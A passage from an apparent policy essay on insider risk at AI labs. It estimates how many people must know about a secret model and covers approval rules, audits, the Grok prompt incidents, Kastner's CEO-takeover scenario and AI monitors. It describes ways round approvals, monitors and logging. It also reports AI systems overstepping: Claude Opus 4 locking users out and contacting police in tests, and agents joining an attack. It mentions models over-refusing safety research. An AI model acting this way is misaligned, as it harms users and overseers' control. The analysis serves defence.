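If *c* is 2% and *m* is 30%, each approver accepts about 31% of the time, and two independent approvers both accept about 9.9% of the time. That is roughly 250 times the 0.04% for collusion alone. Adding a third approver lowers the figure to 3.1%. Keeping two approvers but checking the purpose well enough to cut *m* to 2% lowers it to 0.16%, so in this example better checking reduces the risk far more than a third approver does.

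Even 9.9% may be too low, because the approvers read the same request. Suppose that 30% of false purposes would convince anyone and the rest would convince no honest person. The chance that two approvers both accept is then about 30%, so a second approver adds almost no protection. Approvers are independent only if they check different things. For example, one might ask the project's leader whether the copy is needed, while another looks up the approval in a list that the leader doesn't control.

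An approver picked at random from another department may have to take the requester's explanation on trust. Barrett and colleagues point out that reviewers of sensitive actions need enough context to know what an action does and why a colleague would need it, and that teammates can spot even well-disguised misuse. A lab could require one approver from the requester's team and another picked at random from outside it, although the teammate shouldn't report to the requester.

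### Knowing participants or misled helpers

By the same arithmetic, if two random approvers have accepted a secret request, there is an 88% chance that both were misled when *m* is 30%, but only a 24% chance when *m* is 2%. In the second case, at least one approver probably knows. Checking the purpose stops most secret requests. It also means that a secret model that gets through probably has an accomplice among its approvers, which is the main way multi-party authorization raises the number of people who must know.

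Without such checks, the rule mostly adds misled helpers, who still increase the risk of exposure. In the earlier example of a crew with two knowing participants and 13 who believed the project was official, the chance of exposure within a year was about 31%. Adding four misled approvers, each as likely as the 13 to find out and report, would raise it to about 38%.

The number of approvers also depends on whether the company uses the same people each time. A hidden change that needs two approvals at each of four steps could involve as many as eight people or as few as two. With eight, each person sees only one part of the project. If the same two people approve every step, they see all of it and have the best chance of noticing that the parts don't fit, but then only two approvers have to be willing or misled.

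### Controls at Anthropic and Google

Many recommendations for protecting weights go back to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers, including Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, identified about 40 ways to attack weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. It also defined five security levels, from SL1, which would stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states.

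RAND made its recommendations to prevent theft, so they help only partly against a model that never leaves the company. An employee who runs a secret copy on the lab's own machines doesn't have to get the weights past the network's outer defences. But having fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access would make both theft and secret use harder.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argued for multi-party control before RAND's report appeared. It describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems and staff must ask a coworker for temporary access, giving a business reason. It says even new labs without a large company's resources can achieve this. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls, which were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state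 attackers.

That same month, Anthropic amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude both state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders. Its April 2026 risk update also excludes sophisticated insiders. Anyone who can request access to the weights under the two-party rule counts as a sophisticated insider. The rule may well deter them, but outsiders can't treat it as proof that an insider would need an accomplice to train or deploy a secret model.

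Progress since RAND's report is hard to measure from outside. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, a level meant to stop cybercrime groups and insider threats but not states. That is a rough overall judgement, and a company could be rated SL3 despite weak controls on its own senior researchers.

According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, at least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to the company's source code. Another chapter of Google's book treats this kind of code review as a form of multi-party authorization. Borg is the system that runs jobs across Google's clusters. When someone tries to start a program on it, software checks whether the program meets the policy for that service. By default, the program must come from submitted code, which generally means someone has reviewed it. Its settings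 must go through the same process.

The check applies even if the employee is otherwise allowed to start the program. Changing a service's policy also requires a reviewed code change. Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a job no longer complies.

These rules could make a secret model considerably harder to run, but Google designed them to protect user data. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can run with fewer controls. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit repeated changes to machine-learning code, so it exempts them and uses alternative controls that it doesn't describe. A secret training run could fall within this exemption.

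Anthropic's code review has a similar limit. Carlucci and colleagues report that people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, but that research code reaches the main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code does. At both companies, the work most like secret training may get the least review, mainly because researchers change their code so often.

### The changes to Grok

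xAI had two public failures of approval in 2025, both involving the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. The first was the February instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

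On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt that Grok used to answer posts on X. Grok then started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorized, required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and violated company policies. It also said that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes, but didn't name the person or explain how they got around the review.

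xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. The promise of new checks suggests that the earlier review was partly a matter of custom. If one employee can make a change without a second person's approval, the company has a rule about review but no software that reliably enforces it.

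Both changes needed few people. Babuschkin's account of February involves one employee, and xAI has not said whether anyone helped in May. A prompt is ordinary text, so changing it takes no chips or training data. Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok's odd replies were public. A similar change to a model used only inside a company could go unnoticed longer, especially if it affected few conversations. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders compare Grok's behaviour with its instructions, but only if the published text is the one in use.

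### When leaders appoint the approvers

All the figures above assume that the initiator can't choose who is eligible to approve, but a chief executive often can. If 2% of staff would knowingly approve a secret model, a company the size of Anthropic, with about 5,300 people, has around 106 such employees, and an executive who can appoint approvers needs only two of them. An executive also influences promotions and pay, so even approvers who don't want to help might hesitate to refuse.

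*AI Integrity* warns that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls. They may also influence the reviews meant to check them. It notes that junior researchers and engineers are also a risk because they work directly with the training systems and attract less attention than executives.

Whoever writes the access policy may have more power than any approver, because the policy sets how many approvals an action needs, who can give them and who is exempt. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents often don't identify this person. They also observed that code reviewers judge changes one at a time, so nobody may be checking the combined effect of accumulated exceptions.

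Companies need some way to override their controls, because an approval system can fail or a service can break when no approver is awake. At Google, a developer can run unreviewed code in an emergency but has to give a justification. The system logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Using the override may therefore alert more people than an ordinary approval does, but the notifications help only if the recipients are willing to question an executive.

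### Limits on executives

A company can apply least privilege to executives, giving them only the access their work requires. A chief executive rarely needs to copy weights or edit logs personally. Executives without standing access must request it or ask an engineer to make the request, and either way another person sees it. The rule works best if at least one approver doesn't report to the executive and the executive can't remove that approver without someone else's agreement.

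Anthropic's 2026 safety policy appears to support something like this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads it as recommending that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and as naming RAND's SL4. That recommendation doesn't commit Anthropic to do the same, and the company's exclusion of sophisticated insiders shows that it is far from meeting that standard.

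Employees can help enforce such limits if they know the rules. Anthropic's public plan for future safety work, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, omits some details of the company's current protections, but it states that all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. Sharing the full plan this widely may show a dishonest employee where the protections are weak, but it also lets thousands of people notice when a leader asks for something the plan doesn't allow.

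Another safeguard is internal audit, a team inside the company that checks whether its controls work. The team reports directly to the board, so the chief executive wouldn't be the only person to hear the results. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that internal audit is standard at listed companies and financial firms, and they would let a frontier lab's auditors examine access controls, logs, release decisions and override rights. An auditor could list everyone who can bypass an approval, count how often they have done so and ask whether the approvers were independent.

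Gomez and colleagues expect audits of decision rights and oversight to be fairly cheap, cause little delay and stay valid for a long time, because these arrangements change slowly. Audits of access controls and logs cost more and involve critical systems, but they usually don't delay a release. Either kind would disrupt work less than retesting each model.

A secret deployment could start and finish between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly one major release every 110 days, which would allow about three between audits. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives, but these take more of the staff's time. Auditors also normally work from a plan that the board approves in advance, and a secret project won't be on it. Auditors would have a better chance of finding one if the plan included random checks of approvals and running jobs.

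Independence may be even harder to achieve. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett's warning that auditors could struggle to remain independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An outside firm would be less subject to the chief executive's control, but it would need access to sensitive information and might want the company to hire it again. The board must also act on what it hears. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks this broad yet exist at frontier labs. The EU's Code of Practice may encourage them, because companies that sign it must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages its most serious risks.

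All these controls slow down work, and *AI Integrity* predicts that labs will resist them for that reason unless researchers make them easier to use. Delays cost the most during a large run. By the earlier figures, a 58,000-chip run uses $250,000 to $500,000 of chip time an hour, so waiting an hour for approval to restart it would cost that much. A lab could avoid most of these delays by approving the run once, with a fixed size and end date, and letting operators restart it freely within those limits. It could reserve the slower approvals for actions that are rarely urgent, such as adding an approver or turning off a log.

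## How AI that does research engineering changes the count

Approval rules set a minimum number of people who see a request. That minimum matters more as AI takes over the work behind the requests, because fewer employees learn about the work by doing it.

AI agents could lower the count by replacing engineers who would otherwise have to help train or deploy a secret model. They also give staff less reason to read code and logs, so fewer people would come across the model by accident. But agents may also make the project harder if some of them monitor the work or refuse to do it.

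### Operators and approvers

Suppose a project would need *N* operators without AI, AI does a share *a* of their work, and the company's software requires approval from *A* people. The number of people whose help the project needs is then:

*N* × (1 − *a*) + *A*

| Share of operators' work that AI does | Operators left | Approvers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
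| 75% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With eight operators and two approvers, automating 75% of the operators' work cuts the number of people who must know from ten to four. Further automation can't reduce it below two unless the company automates approval as well. The approvers are a fifth of the original ten people but half of the remaining four, so a company that drops its approval rule after automating most of its engineering loses more protection than it would have before.

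The formula assumes that the remaining work can be pooled. If each of the eight operators is a specialist and AI does three quarters of each job, the remaining work would fill two people's time, but the project might still need all eight for their skills. A larger original crew would also leave more people in the count. If a new frontier model needs 300 operators, automating 75% of their work leaves enough for 75 people. AI would have to do about 97% of the work to bring the crew down to ten.

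Most of these helpers may not know that the model is unsanctioned, so agents would mainly replace people who had been misled. In the earlier example, a crew of two knowing participants and 13 misled helpers had about a 31% chance of exposure within a year. If agents replaced ten of the 13, the chance would fall to 11%.

### How much of the work AI does now

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September.

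Some of that rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The May figure covers only lines merged to production, and the company's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. The filing doesn't define "contribution".

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method for producing such figures and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

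OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months.

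The newest evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant.

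Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

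Two experiments on open-ended research had very different results. In one, Anthropic had Claude agents research whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

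Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Engineering without good research judgement could be enough for a secret model. A group that repeats an old training run, or makes a small change to an existing model, already knows what it wants to do. So agents would help most with the projects that need the fewest people to begin with. A group trying to surpass the company's best model would still need researchers who can tell which results to trust.

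### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the people

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, which saves her 27% of her week. If eight operators each save that much, AI does the work of about two of them, and six are still needed. Applying the 90% to all of their work would wrongly suggest that only one is needed.

OpenAI divides AI research into six activities: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Writing code falls mostly under building. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce.

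Anthropic hired thousands of people while Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code. Its headcount grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Those fixes raised Claude's share of the code without taking over anyone's existing job.

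OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday needs the same caution. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

AI agents can reduce the number of people needed for a secret training run by monitoring it as well as by writing code. OpenAI reports notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes about five people, and an agent can do the same work continuously.

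A 100-day run lasts 2,400 hours, which is equivalent to 300 to 600 tasks of four to eight hours each. If half of those tasks needed a person to step in once, people would intervene one and a half to three times a day. Two or three people could share that work, instead of five working in shifts. This extrapolation is rough because the tasks researchers give to agents may be harder or easier than watching a run.

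### Fewer people to notice

The GPT-4.5 team found its strangest bug by discussing it with one another. If a secret team asks colleagues for help with such a bug, those colleagues see some of its work. Asking an AI agent instead may avoid this.

People at OpenAI already ask each other for help less often. Attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support.

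An Anthropic employee described the same change as a loss. Asking a colleague for a little help with a script used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the colleague who would have helped no longer learns what the project is.

Staff also read a smaller share of the code. If engineers contribute 45 times as much code as in 2024 and each reads only as much as before, they read about 2% of it. They may read faster now, and agents can summarize changes for them, but Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and engineers who rely on a summary see only what the agent included.

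The number of cases that people read has hardly changed either. In April, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 agent sessions a week. In August, the company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

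About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, nearly six for every employee. Thirty agents on an unapproved project would be 0.1% of that total. Ten new engineers on the same project would need desks, managers and salaries, and their colleagues would expect to hear what they were working on.

### Kastner's scenario

Kastner describes how far this could go in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario set mainly in 2027. The chief executive of a company called OpenBrain wants its AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the technical skill to make them so and doesn't dare ask his engineers.

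By then, AI runs most of the company's software research. The chief executive can use a version of the model that never refuses a request, and nobody monitors or logs his conversations with it. The model tells him that a team of its copies could do the work. The main obstacle is the company's security, which is mostly AI monitors that alert people on the security and alignment teams.

He already has many administrative permissions. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees on those teams that he is secretly investigating insider threats. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so the story is believable. The employees give him access, some of the monitoring is turned off, and the agents train a hidden loyalty into the company's models. The models then pass it on to their successors.

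In this story, one person knows what is happening and a few others have been misled. The count no longer includes the people who would have written the code or prepared the data, only those who control access.

Kastner states four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, either because the tests are too weak or because the company doesn't run them.
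- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner acknowledges some tension between the first two, because it is unclear how a company that can't check a model's goals could be sure of giving it the right ones. The chief executive also couldn't tell from outside whether a model was faithfully helping him or using him, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. Kastner suggests that this might deter some people.

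The plot also depends on conditions that a company could change. OpenBrain lets its chief executive have broad permissions and access to a model that never refuses, and it doesn't log what he does with the model. Kastner notes that a more mature organization might have limited the chief executive's access and required several people to approve it.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree widely about how likely a chief executive is to use AI to become dictator. Assuming AI itself doesn't take over, their estimates range from 2% to 20%. These are personal guesses about a much larger event than training a secret model.

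### The people who would be left

Banerjee argues that such a plan is risky if AI can do only some of the research, because too many people who might report it are still involved. He expects someone who wants a secret loyalty to wait until AI can pass the loyalty on to later models, because repeating the work by hand for each new model would risk discovery every time.

Current figures support him. Even if the 26% of research that Claude leads needed no people, which isn't what the figure means, a crew of eight would fall only to six. With two approvers, the total would be eight instead of ten.

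His argument will weaken as automation improves, perhaps before AI can do everything. He thinks an AI system with junior-level engineering and research skills might be able to make its successors loyal, if it can also complete a whole project and understands the company's oversight well. OpenAI already claims to have an AI research intern. It still needs frequent help, so it may not be able to do this, but AI with the required engineering skill may arrive soon.

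Anthropic also plans to add people by embedding outside evaluators from several organizations, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Although agents can replace an engineer who might have objected, they can't replace an evaluator whose presence the company has promised to the public.

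Automation could also leave better evidence. Agents exchange instructions as text on the company's machines, where software can record every word, whereas two engineers can plan a secret project in conversation and leave no record. METR was able to count the messages between OpenAI's agents after the July break-in, which would have been impossible if 1,200 people had spoken in person instead.

When AI agents do the research engineering, fewer employees witness a project, but a lab that keeps complete records has more documentation of it. Those records make up for the lost witnesses only if someone reads them and the person running the project can't turn off logging. OpenBrain's chief executive had a model that kept no logs, so his plan left no witnesses and no transcript. Labs may therefore need to guard permission to run an agent without logging more closely than permission to start a training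 job.

### AI monitors and approvers

Software can monitor far more work than people can. An automated system checks every agent action on Anthropic's main internal platform before it takes effect. In August the system analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

The same capacity could make strict approval practical. Two human approvals for every training job at ByteDance would have taken the full working day of 36 people. An AI system could compare each job with the list of approved projects in seconds and refer only the mismatches to a person. This would cover the small runs that human approvers would never have time to examine, including those that produce private variants.

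Most current monitors check for misbehaviour or faults, not for missing approvals. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for example, checks for bugs, security flaws and other defects. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but this doesn't show that it would detect an unapproved project.

Adding AI approvers also gives less protection than adding human ones. Three copies of one model, given the same request and instructions, will probably make the same mistake. In the earlier arithmetic, a second approver added almost nothing when both relied on the same explanation, and identical models come close to that case. Using models from different companies would help, as would giving each one different records to check.

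A chief executive who wanted 20 human analysts to ignore something would have to persuade each of them, and any of them might ask why. If copies of an AI monitor did the analysts' work, one administrator could change every copy at once by editing the monitor's instructions. Kastner therefore suggests using many independent layers of monitoring, so that no person or AI system understands the whole arrangement.

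If AI does all the operators' work and replaces both human approvers, the formula gives a total of zero. Only the initiator, and perhaps whoever maintains the monitors, has to know. Keeping people as approvers for a few actions, such as copying weights or turning off a log, would give up little of the time that automation saves.

### Would a model refuse or report?

In April 2025, Forethought recommended that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties. It also described how a company might end up without such a rule. Engineers ask for ethical limits, management says these would harm productivity, and the company trains the system to follow any legal instruction, which may include an instruction to insert a secret loyalty.

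Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It also asks Claude to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone at the company is training it without authorization.

However, a model, like a misled helper, can refuse only what it recognizes. An agent that prepares 60,000 artificial conversations for a training job may be unable to tell them from data for a safety experiment. To tell the difference, it would need access to the list of approved projects, as an analyst would.

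Models that refuse too readily cause a different problem, because researchers who are often refused will ask for a model that refuses less. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, partly over concerns about taking part in their own training.

Developers are more cautious about letting models report wrongdoing. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police. It did this when it found serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. The constitution now asks Claude to basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorization, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, lists whistleblowing among the goals a model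 must not adopt for itself.

These limits are reasonable because a model that sees a small part of a project could easily accuse an innocent person, and even a tiny error rate across 30,000 agents would produce many false reports. But a model that reports only to the people it works for may report a secret project to the person running it. A lab could instead let its agents report to an internal audit team, whose members would decide which reports deserve attention.

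There is little evidence that agents would use such a channel well. About 500 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents didn't join the July attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. If any of the 500 tried to warn staff, the warning didn't work.

A refusal can help even if the model doesn't report it, because it usually leaves a record. Someone who rewords a request six times before an agent accepts it creates an entry for each attempt, and a reviewer could find those entries.

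### Models that never refuse

This protection depends on which version of the model someone uses. Labs keep "helpful only" versions, like the one in Anthropic's virology trial, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's main general-use models, and the company says that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

No lab seems to have published how many employees can use a helpful-only version. Employees who test for dangerous capabilities or build safeguards have the clearest need for one. A chief executive has no obvious need, but could probably get access by asking, unless the company's rules prevent that.

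Someone who can read the weights and train on them could also make a version without refusals, since this change in behaviour would need only a small training run. One person might be enough to make this kind of private variant. Refusals built into the official model therefore do little to stop research and engineering staff who already have both permissions, unless the company controls access to the weights and checks small training jobs.

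Kastner would require every sufficiently powerful model to follow the company's published rules, including models that only employees use. This requirement would hinder evaluators, who can't measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to answer questions about them.

Forethought recommends that labs guard models without safeguards closely enough to stop even senior executives from using them without authorization. This is easier to reconcile with testing. A lab could keep helpful-only versions on a few machines, log every conversation, and require two people to approve each user. It could also cut those machines off from the training clusters and the company's code. Evaluators could still test the models, because measuring a model's knowledge of virology, for example, doesn't require letting it train another model.
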